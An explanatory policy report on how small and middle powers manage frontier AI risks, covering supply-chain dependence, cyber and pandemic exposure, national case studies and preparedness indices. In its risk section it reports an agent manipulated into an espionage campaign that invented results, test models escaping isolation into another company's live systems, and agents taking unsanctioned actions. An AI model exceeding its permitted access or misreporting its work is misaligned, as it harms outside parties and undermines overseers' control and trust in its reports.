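# How small and middle powers prepare for the risks of advanced AI

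## Which countries are meant and what they are preparing for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. A handful of companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and the other 190 or so countries buy, rent or download what those companies offer. These models will still affect those countries' hospital computer networks, labour markets and armed forces. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the rest of the world has little say in how the two countries build, test and govern the technology. Preparedness here means what a government can do before harm occurs when it has no authority over the companies that make the models.

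### Producer states, dependent states and the powers in between

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", though it adds that the dependence varies in degree. South Korea makes memory chips that AI processors need and trains its own models, while most Pacific island states do neither. All of these countries count as dependent because none hosts a company at the frontier.

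International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as one of several equally disputed ranks, from hegemon down to small power. Scholars rank states by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international institutions, or how a country's diplomats describe it.

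Writers on AI define middle powers more narrowly, and their definitions cover different countries. The policy analyst Anton Leicht means the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues found that too restrictive, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the study's sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making affects how others use frontier models. The London think tank Chatham House uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops.

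Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as middle powers, even though Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. They do so because outside estimates put both firms below 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the threshold for a frontier model in a 2025 California law. A single much larger training run by either firm would move its country above that threshold.

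Here a middle power is an advanced or large economy outside the United States and China with some industrial, financial or diplomatic weight, such as Japan, Germany, India or Brazil. A small state is one whose population, budget and market are too small for it to influence AI development alone, such as Estonia or Papua New Guinea. Some countries fit neither box well. The United Arab Emirates has fewer people than many small states, yet it and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the money that governments outside the two producer states have publicly committed to AI projects of their own, by the count in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

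### Who controls each layer of the AI stack

AI applications, such as chatbots and programs that help hospitals read scans, depend on energy, chips, data centres, models and data. These layers and the applications themselves make up the AI stack. A country can be strong in one layer and very weak in another.

Energy is the layer that most governments can do something about, since most countries can generate electricity at home. But electricity is of little use for AI without chips, and the United States and China accounted for about 70% of the electricity that data centres used worldwide in 2024, according to International Energy Agency estimates in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026).

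Supply is most concentrated at the chip layer. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI processors but do not make them. Almost all the world's AI computing power comes from a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports that the foundry belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and that the high-bandwidth memory used with the processors depends on the South Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung. Each of these steps in the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that whoever owns it can deny it to others.

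China produces its own AI models but depends on foreign chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the 2026 output of Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall by using computing power abroad remotely and by obtaining smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites a think-tank estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of the AI computing power China uses, and smuggled chips another fifth.

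Compute means chips and the data centres that house them. The most widely cited figure is that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the compute for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite it from CNAS, which took it from a June 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving 18% for everyone else. The difference between the estimates does not show that the rest of the world is catching up, because the older one measured the performance of chip clusters and the newer one traced where chips went.

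The number of data centres in a country is a poor measure of its computing power. Germany has 529, Britain 523 and China 449, according to Stanford figures reported by La Nación, but the three would not rank in that order by computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A data centre in Europe or Asia may therefore belong to a company under American law.

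In the model layer, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones five, according to La Nación's account of the Stanford data. Training a frontier model costs more than most states can afford. Running a finished model, known as inference, is much cheaper, and dependent states can do it themselves with open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A government that does so no longer needs the developer's permission from day to day, though it still needs chips and depends on someone else to release the next version. The models that governments have trained from scratch are far behind. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) calculates that about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion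 for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026.

Data and applications are the layers a country can most easily control itself. A health ministry, for example, holds its own patient records and decides what an AI tool may do on a ward. But CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that a country can write the rules for a system while the chips, frontier model and cloud beneath it stay under American control. Every layer also needs skilled people, who are concentrated in the United States and China. According to Newsroom America, the Carnegie Endowment looked at over 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and found that three-quarters had employers in those two countries.

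Governments have responded with projects they call "sovereign AI", a term whose meaning varies widely. CNAS defines it as a government-backed initiative with material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Chatham House defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which a country might achieve without owning a data centre. The term is clear only when the writer specifies which part of the AI stack a government controls. By mid-2026, CNAS had found sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, but very few of those countries had working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

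Both organisations conclude that even the United States and China cannot achieve complete self-sufficiency. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, concludes that other states are therefore choosing between forms of managed dependency.

### The risks

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first four items below fall within those categories, and the last two concern relations between states.

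- In an AI-enabled cyberattack, intruders use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power company's network faster than its engineers can repair them.
- In biological or chemical misuse, a model gives a novice the expert help needed to make a weapon, which several developers could not rule out for biological weapons when they tested new models in 2025.
- Loss of control means that an AI system takes harmful actions and the people responsible for it cannot correct it or shut it down.
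- Economic disruption could take the form of firms automating office work faster than their former staff find other jobs, while most of the profits go abroad.
- A military imbalance arises if a hostile neighbour's forces plan and process intelligence with frontier AI and a country's own forces cannot.
- Loss of access means that a model on which banks and ministries rely stops working for foreigners, as two of the most advanced American models did for some weeks in June 2026.

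The first three risks can harm a country that hardly uses AI, but loss of access does the most harm where AI has been adopted most thoroughly. A government can therefore raise one risk while lowering another.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattack. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had manipulated the company's coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the campaign as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. They add that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and that the operators had to check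 the model's work because it overstated its findings and invented results.

Models have improved since then. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies tested several on a simulated intrusion into a weakly defended company network, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, which anyone with enough hardware can run, succeeded in one out of ten. The British body, the AI Security Institute, is the best known of the AI security (or safety) institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks.

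The second case involved no attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models got out and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the models did what their instructions asked, and that the failure lay with the people who reduced the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. They reject the description, common in the press, of models that had "gone rogue". If they are right, the incident is weak evidence that AI systems pursue their own aims, but it is still good evidence that a developer can lose control of a test and leave an outsider to bear the consequences. A dependent state is in the outsider's position, and it also cannot regulate the laboratory.

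Both accounts come from the developers, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect AI companies of advertising the dangers of their products for commercial reasons. That suspicion applies less to the AI Security Institute, which is a government tester. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during ten evaluation runs.

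### Exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to respond

The same hazard does very different damage in different countries, and four terms help explain why. One example is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, on a country whose public hospitals all share one records system. Ransomware has already halted health services, and Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 in response to a ransomware campaign against its government.

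Exposure is the extent to which a hazard could reach a country's people, economy and infrastructure. It is very high here because one intrusion could affect every hospital ward in the country. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more likely to be harmed when a hazard arrives, such as software that nobody has updated for years or patients who have no other hospital within reach.

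Coping capacity is what the country can use immediately to absorb the shock, respond and recover. If the hospitals keep backups off the network and the nurses can work from paper charts, surgery may resume within days. Adaptive capacity covers the policies and institutions that reduce the risk over the medium and long term, such as a law requiring hospitals to report attacks and a budget for replacing old systems on schedule.

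The four can move in different directions. A country that still keeps its records on paper has little exposure to ransomware, even if its hospitals are poor. Its exposure rises as soon as it digitises those records, but the adaptive capacity to manage it may take a decade to build.

AI increases the risk mainly by multiplying attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the need for skilled labour used to limit how many networks criminals could attack, and that frontier models are removing that limit. In the campaigns they reviewed, attackers still got in through familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so a hospital can do much to reduce its vulnerability without frontier AI. But its coping capacity suffers if its security team relies on a foreign model to investigate intrusions and the supplier withdraws that model during an attack.

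### Four strategies

A government outside the two producer states can align with one of them, usually the United States, and bargain for dependable access to its models and chips. It can build part of the AI stack, alone or with other countries. It can adopt AI already on the market and harden its infrastructure and public services against attack and disruption. Or it can press for internationally agreed limits on what frontier developers anywhere may build and release.

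Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine these approaches by negotiating access guarantees, running AI models domestically, keeping open-weight models as a hedge, and spending steadily on basic cyber security. Few governments can afford to do everything at once. Which to fund first depends on whether an ally would keep supplying AI against its own interests, and on the size of the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. It also depends on whether smaller countries have anything that Washington or Beijing needs badly enough to bargain for.

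## How economy, geography, alliances and institutions shape exposure

New Zealand and Singapore are both rich island states with five or six million people, but the harms of advanced AI would affect them differently. Singapore sells financial and professional services, which AI models can increasingly perform. New Zealand sells milk, meat and fruit, which no model can replace, but its farms and trucks run on petrol and diesel that arrive by sea. These differences affect which risks a country faces first, how much damage they do and which of the four strategies is worth paying for.

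Researchers have measured some of these effects, such as the difference in pandemic deaths between islands and other countries. Many others are inferences about harms that have not happened yet.

### Economy

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, mostly affects office work, so countries where more people work at desks have more jobs exposed to it. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, estimate that about 32% of jobs in high-income economies are exposed, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. They use an index that the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, built with a Polish research institute. The index starts from a list of nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official classification of occupations. Its designers scored how feasible it is to automate each task, using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review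 and an AI model's ratings, then averaged the scores within each occupation.

Gmyrek and colleagues also looked at how much AI exposure scores vary among the tasks within an occupation. If nearly all of a payroll clerk's tasks score high, an employer could do without the clerk. A lawyer's tasks range from drafting standard letters to appearing in court, so AI is more likely to take over only part of the job. They found that jobs AI could assist make up fairly similar shares of employment in rich and poor countries, while jobs it could replace make up a larger share in rich ones.

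Singapore's exposure to generative AI is well above even the high-income average. The ILO estimates that 42.2% of its jobs are exposed, the highest share among the nine Southeast Asian countries with data, according to Human Resources Online's *New study finds Singapore has ASEAN's highest share of workers*. Professionals, managers, executives and technicians make up about 64% of Singapore's employed residents. Across the region, 22.9% of jobs are exposed, according to the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), and only 3.3% are in the most exposed category.

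Other indexes give very different numbers. The IMF (2024) put 60% of workers in advanced economies in high-exposure occupations. A September 2026 draft from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE (2026), cites an OECD finding that 27% of jobs in member countries are in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The OECD, IMF and ILO each define exposure differently, so a government can use one index to identify which of its workers are most exposed but should not treat any of them as a forecast of unemployment.

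Evidence of actual job losses is mixed. In Southeast Asia, employment in occupations with at least minimal exposure grew from about 66 million in 2017 to 80 million in 2025, which the ILO attributes to broader economic change rather than AI. American software developers are very exposed, yet Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that their number rose by 8.5% in 2025. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and has an interest in that finding. Gmyrek and colleagues, by contrast, cite an American study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13% relative to their less exposed peers. Where researchers have found early harm, it has been to people starting their careers. All these data end by early 2026, and models have become much more capable since.

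Poorer countries have fewer exposed jobs but may see the harm before the benefit. Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers whose jobs AI could replace usually have internet access, even in low-income countries, so employers can replace them quickly. Workers whom AI could help are much more likely to lack a usable connection. The exposed jobs are also disproportionately good ones, including the clerical posts that once brought many women in today's rich countries into paid work. However, Gmyrek and colleagues also found that the standard index overstates exposure in developing countries, because surveys show that workers there do fewer of the analytical tasks most exposed to AI than workers with the same job title in rich countries.

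When a country depends on a few export sectors, job losses in one of them can become a national problem. In the Philippines, 28.1% of jobs are exposed to AI, partly because foreign companies pay Filipino firms to answer calls and process documents. If an American client switches to an AI system, the Philippines loses the wages, while the client's savings and the developer's profits stay in the United States. New Zealand's main exports don't face this kind of substitution, though its farmers would suffer if AI caused a recession among their customers. Nobody has yet documented a country losing a whole export sector to AI, so this risk is inferred from the kind of work the exporters do.

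Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, argues that the United States can cushion its displaced workers by taxing AI developers, and that middle powers will find this much harder. Suppose a Dutch insurer replaces a hundred claims handlers with a subscription to an American model. The Dutch treasury loses income tax on their wages and gains some corporate tax if the insurer becomes more profitable, but the developer books its own profit elsewhere. If the employer is also foreign, very little is left to tax. Leicht gives no revenue figures, and the size of the effect would depend on how much of the gain local companies keep. Small states can also gain, as Ireland did when its low taxes helped draw Google, Meta and Microsoft to Dublin. But *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, notes that Ireland could not block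 European Union rulings on its tax arrangements with Apple.

### Digital government and Costa Rica's emergency

Governments that put their services online save time and money, but they also give attackers more targets. The United Arab Emirates is going further than most. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that the country aims to deliver half of federal services with AI agents within two years and plans to train 80,000 federal employees to work with them. An agent that can issue a permit in seconds spares a business weeks of waiting, but if intruders take control of the agent, or its foreign supplier withdraws the model, permits stop everywhere at once unless enough officials still know how to issue them by hand.

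Estonia had already moved much of its banking and administration online when a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, which RSIS describes as state-linked, disrupted banks, ministries and newspapers. It improved its defences and carried on digitising. It now keeps copies of essential government records on servers in Luxembourg that remain under Estonian jurisdiction, an arrangement it calls a data embassy.

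Costa Rica was much less ready. In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, broke into the finance ministry, stole tax data, encrypted servers and demanded 10 million dollars, later doubling the demand. The government refused to pay. The ministry had to shut down its online tax and customs systems, so customs officers went back to paper forms and containers piled up at the ports. The gang also attacked other public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president, and by mid-May the government had counted 27 affected institutions.

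At the end of May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. Staff switched off the national digital health records system to stop the attack from spreading. Doctors wrote their notes by hand, and clinics postponed tens of thousands of appointments.

When the Conti ransomware group attacked Costa Rica in 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, it used stolen login details and hacking tools that criminals had relied on for years, and did not need AI. Costa Rica was exposed because it had centralised its tax, customs and health records, and its poor protection of them made it vulnerable. Its capacity to cope came partly from Spain and the United States, which sent technical help. If AI multiplies the number of attacks, those countries might be too busy defending their own networks to help again.

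### Geography

Distance helps most against hazards that travel with people. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared age-adjusted excess mortality (deaths above what earlier trends predicted) in 193 countries during 2020 and 2021. The 48 island states averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, while the other 145 averaged 194.3. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, the five that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, averaged slightly fewer deaths than expected.

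Among the islands that closed their borders completely, longer closures were associated with lower mortality (correlation of −0.62). Boyd and colleagues found no significant correlation among non-island countries. This fits the idea that border closures work better for countries without land borders.

But some of their other results are hard to explain by geography alone. The nine islands that never imposed a full closure had lower average mortality than the islands that did. Western Europe, where most countries have land borders, averaged 27.4 excess deaths per 100,000, well below the figure for islands. Wealth and good health services evidently explain much of the difference.

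The study is relevant to AI because AI could make it easier to engineer a pathogen, as Boyd and colleagues note. An island would probably have an advantage in an engineered pandemic too, if its government closed the border in time. A pathogen that spread for weeks before anyone fell ill would reduce that advantage.

The same distance becomes a danger when ships stop coming. Matt Boyd, who runs a New Zealand research consultancy, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, have studied both the protection and the danger that isolation brings. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states as places where people might survive a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) assessed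 which islands could still feed themselves if smoke or volcanic ash blocked much of the sunlight, a disaster that quarantine cannot keep out. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared the most resilient.

New Zealand is vulnerable even with enough food, because its farms need fuel and machinery, its energy supply has weak points, and it cannot manufacture many essential components. Boyd and Wilson warned that failures in these systems could lead to rapid social breakdown. In a later summary of the work, they suggest that most countries should develop foods that can grow with little sunlight, while Australia and New Zealand should concentrate on keeping transport, energy and manufacturing going without trade.

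Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, extend the argument to AI. They call a collapse of trade New Zealand's greatest vulnerability, because nearly every global catastrophe would lead to one. AI could contribute to such a collapse by causing a failure that spreads across electricity, communications, transport and finance, or by worsening a conflict between the great powers. Boyd and Wilson give strong evidence that New Zealand depends on imports, but they offer no probability that AI would interrupt those imports, and any estimate is a matter of judgement.

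In 2026 conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which showed that concern about fuel supplies was justified. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, found that New Zealand's two official long-term briefings on hazards and national security mentioned liquid fuel only in a phrase in an annex containing the national risk register. In 2023 Boyd and Wilson had recommended updating the national fuel plan. New Zealand's renewable electricity would still supply power in a fuel crisis, but most of the country's tractors and trucks cannot run on it.

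Electricity also affects where companies put data centres. The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy and has attracted many of them. European countries are at a disadvantage because their electricity costs much more than it does in the United States. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country without data centres depends on undersea cables to reach AI systems elsewhere. Tonga lost its only international cable to a volcanic eruption in January 2022 and waited about five weeks for a repair. Singapore has more than 25 cables, by RSIS's count, and over 70 data centres, so losing one cable would have little effect.

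A hostile neighbour can attack data centres directly. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Payments, banking and consumer services failed across the region. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, connects the damage to how quickly companies had been building data centres in the Gulf.

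Cloud companies normally store customers' data at several nearby sites so that the service continues if one fails. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because strikes in the region damaged several sites at the same time. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area. A ministry that had kept all its data at home for the sake of sovereignty could not have done so quickly. Estonia, which borders Russia, avoids this problem by keeping a copy in its data embassy, beyond the range of an attack on the country.

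### Alliances

An ally can warn a small state of an attack, help defend it and give it access to AI it could not build itself. New Zealand shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Estonia and the Netherlands belong to NATO, and Estonia hosts the alliance's centre for cyber defence research. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates moved closer to the United States and won OpenAI's first Stargate data centre project abroad, a cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt of power.

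The drone strikes revealed a risk of such partnerships. After the attack, an Iranian news agency published a list of what Iran's Revolutionary Guard considered legitimate targets, including facilities of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. RUSI judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati data centres on purpose and highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them. Whether or not they were, Iran could damage a prominent American company and frighten investors away from the Gulf. A country that hosts American AI infrastructure may therefore become a target in an American war even if it does not fight.

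The physical damage and the interruption to services were measured, but the claim that the American connection caused the attack is a reasonable inference. RUSI offers its explanations of Iran's motive as plausible, not proven. Iran also struck many other targets in the Gulf, so the United Arab Emirates might have been attacked even without American data centres.

Access also comes with legal conditions. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies based in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Chatham House reports that this worries even close allies. A Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that Canada's sovereignty over its data is at risk if another country can claim legal control of data stored in Canada. China requires companies that store data in its territory to give the state access, so a country that switched to Chinese suppliers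 would be exposed to the Chinese government instead.

Alliances also influence what a government worries about. Officials who get most of their intelligence from Washington may come to see AI mainly as a contest with China and pay less attention to fuel stocks or hospital software at home. This is a plausible inference, but hard to measure. Leicht describes the opposite failure. European officials told him that visits from the heads of American AI companies had made them more sceptical of rapid progress, because they suspected a sales pitch. He proposes that American security officials share what they know with allies, and that people in each country work out what it means locally. Without that local work, a government is likely to copy its ally's priorities or dismiss them.

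Singapore has tried to avoid tying itself to either the United States or China. RSIS reports that Google and Amazon have committed large investments there, while Huawei and Alibaba also run AI projects in the city. This policy keeps more suppliers available and makes Singapore useful to both powers, but it would be harder to maintain if either one made its best technology conditional on excluding the other. Countries outside an alliance also have less help when they face coercion, although membership does not always prevent it. China put pressure on Lithuania, a member of both the European Union and NATO, in a diplomatic dispute in 2022, which RSIS gives as an example of small-state vulnerability.

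### Institutions

How well a country is governed can affect how much its geography helps or hurts it. In the Covid study, the apparent benefit of long border closures on islands shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Boyd and colleagues took government corruption into account. Islands with less corrupt governments had lower mortality. The test covered only 19 islands, too few to separate the effect of a closed border from that of a government able to run quarantine and testing well. Still, it suggests that other islands should be careful about attributing New Zealand's success to its being an island.

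A government needs technical staff to make any useful decision in an AI-related emergency. RUSI argues that most states do not know which cloud data centres each of their critical services depends on, or where those centres are. Without that information, a minister cannot tell during an outage whether hospitals or pension payments will fail next. Costa Rica could bring in foreign specialists, but they first had to learn systems that its own staff knew better.

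Emergency powers let a government use its expertise quickly. Costa Rica's emergency declaration allowed public bodies to buy equipment and services without the usual delays. Ukraine changed its law shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022 so that ministries could move data to clouds abroad, and RUSI notes that the country kept expanding its digital public services while under attack. The powers were useful because both governments had specific uses for them. A decree cannot recover data that was never backed up, and it has no force over a model developer in California.

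Whether people cooperate in an emergency depends on whether they trust their government. Earlier research linked this trust to better outcomes during Covid, but Boyd and colleagues could not test the link properly because most islands lacked data. Trust might be harder to maintain in an AI emergency, since attackers could use AI to fake a minister's voice while the real minister was asking people to stay off a payment network. Boyd and Wilson argue that governments can build trust in advance by publishing what they know about extreme risks and letting citizens debate what to spend on them. They cite their own survey, in which 56 to 63% of New Zealanders supported institutional reforms to manage global catastrophic risk.

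Making decisions about AI quickly has both benefits and risks. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, can order AI into ministries and schools within months, but it can also deploy a flawed system across the whole government in that time. The Netherlands and Estonia depend on the European Union's slow collective process for some decisions, and Negele and colleagues criticise the EU and its members for fragmented policies and limited awareness of progress at the frontier. A slower government is more likely to see a system's flaws in another country first, but it may also respond late to a real danger.

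### Five countries compared

The table shows how one feature helps and harms each of five countries. The figures for AI use come from Microsoft and give the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. Estonia was outside the top 19 countries, so its share was below the 29.8% of Hungary, which ranked 19th. The entry on Dutch jobs comes from OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU*, which estimates where cheaper AI-assisted work might increase demand. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that question.

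| Country | Working-age people using generative AI | How one feature protects it | How the same feature exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 40.5% | Distance made it possible to keep the border fully closed for 709 days during Covid, as Boyd and colleagues record | Fuel and machine parts have to cross an ocean, and Boyd and Wilson consider a collapse of trade its greatest vulnerability |
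| Estonia | Below 29.8% | Digital government makes services efficient and easy to copy to a data embassy abroad | The attack of 2007 could disrupt so much because so much was online |
| Singapore | 60.9% | Its role as a services hub has brought more than 25 undersea cables and 70 data centres, by the count of RSIS | The same services economy leaves 42.2% of jobs exposed to generative AI, on the ILO's estimate |
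| Netherlands | 38.9% | A skilled workforce gives it one of the EU's three largest shares of jobs that may grow with AI, according to OpenAI | Those jobs would rely on AI run largely elsewhere, since Negele and colleagues find that Europe hosts 5% of AI computing infrastructure |
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | Partnership with the United States brought a one-gigawatt AI data centre project | Iranian drones hit two American-owned data centres on its territory, as RUSI describes |

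The share of people who use AI is a poor guide to how much a country would suffer if AI failed or was misused. Estonia has the lowest figure of the five, but its citizens pay taxes, sign contracts and vote online, and an attacker could use AI against those systems whether or not Estonians use chatbots. The Emirati figure has since risen to 73.3%, according to The National. Much of that use is probably casual, and losing it would be an inconvenience. The federal plan for AI agents matters far more to the country's exposure, because it would make public services depend on the models working.

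The comparison also suggests different spending priorities. New Zealand would gain more from fuel reserves and domestic transport that can run without imports than from a national AI model. Singapore has stronger reasons to spend on retraining office workers and on keeping several AI suppliers. Estonia needs copies of its data and working systems beyond the reach of Russian attacks. The United Arab Emirates needs the same protection from Iran, along with air defences for the data centres it has invited in. The Netherlands' most pressing weakness is its limited access to computing power, but it has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs.

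## Scoring national preparedness with indicators

Governments and aid donors want to compare countries' preparedness and see where each one falls short. No single statistic covers needs as different as retraining for Singapore's office workers and fuel reserves for New Zealand, so many governments and donors use a composite index, which combines a large number of statistics into one score. Building an index requires choices at every step, and some of them can change which country ranks first.

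### How to build an index

Index builders first define what they want to measure. "Preparedness for AI" could mean a country's ability to earn money from AI, or its ability to keep hospitals open when criminals use AI to attack them. The builders then choose proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things nobody can observe directly. No statistics office records how fast a country would recover from a large cyberattack, so they might count the country's security specialists instead.

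Proxies come in different units, so builders normalise them, which means converting them to a common scale. Min-max normalisation gives the lowest country in the sample a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1:

```
normalised score = (x − min) / (max − min)
```

Here x is the country's value. If the countries in a sample have between 1 and 13 hospital beds per 1,000 people, a country with 4 beds scores (4 − 1) / (13 − 1) = 0.25. When a high value is bad, as with infant mortality, builders subtract the result from 1. A country's score also depends on the other countries' values. If the country with 13 beds closed some wards, the country with 4 would score higher even though its patients were no better off.

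Builders then weight the scores and aggregate them, usually with an arithmetic or a geometric mean. In both formulas the weights w add up to 1:

```
arithmetic mean = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn
geometric mean  = x1^w1 · x2^w2 · ... · xn^wn
```

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of n scores is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product.

The last step is to compare countries, and the choice of mean can change which country ranks higher. Suppose country A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three equally weighted pillars, and country B scores 0.65 on each. B's arithmetic and geometric means are both 0.65. A's arithmetic mean is 2.1 / 3 = 0.70, which puts it ahead of B, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.243, or about 0.62, which puts it behind.

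With the arithmetic mean, a strength in one pillar can fully offset an equal weakness in another. Country A gains the same 0.03 whether it raises its weak pillar from 0.3 to 0.4 or a strong one from 0.9 to 1.0. On the geometric mean, the first improvement takes A from 0.62 to 0.69 and the second only to 0.65. A country that scores 0 on any pillar also gets a geometric mean of 0. The weights affect the ranking too, since B overtakes A even on the arithmetic mean once the third pillar carries more than about 42% of the weight.

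The best formula depends on the hazard. When companies adopt AI, good broadband may partly make up for a shortage of graduates. Cyberattackers look for the weakest point, and an excellent national response plan does little for a hospital with no backups. The geometric mean suits cyberattacks better, though A's two strong pillars still offset much of its weak one.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

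AI developers mostly judge the risk of a new model by testing what it can do. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that the harm also depends on the society where the model is used. They propose that developers use country assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be, and that governments use them to decide which weaknesses to fix.

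Their framework has three pillars: vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. It counts a country's reliance on digital services as part of its vulnerability and has no separate pillar for exposure. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm a country would suffer if nobody responded, which would have separated it cleanly from coping capacity, but decided such harm would be too hard to measure.

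The table gives the main indicators in the prototype, which covers cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Some background indicators of vulnerability apply to both kinds of attack, including national income, extreme poverty, tax revenue as a share of GDP, the impartiality of the civil service, and democracy and peace.

| Pillar | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
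| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds; infant mortality; crowding and mass gatherings; extremist groups; access to weapons materials and expertise |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software patches | Emergency plans and services; disease surveillance; medical stockpiles; training for first responders and medics |
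| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future specialists; secure software design; protection of critical infrastructure; AI literacy; AI-enabled defence | Long-term health planning; screening of orders for synthetic DNA; threat sharing; citizens' preparedness; AI-enabled disease monitoring |

Gandhi and colleagues present these indicators as a first selection and say that later work should justify each one. They left out loss of control because researchers have not yet worked out what would make a society able to handle it. The prototype also lacks indicators for job losses and for the withdrawal of a foreign model, two of the main risks for a dependent state.

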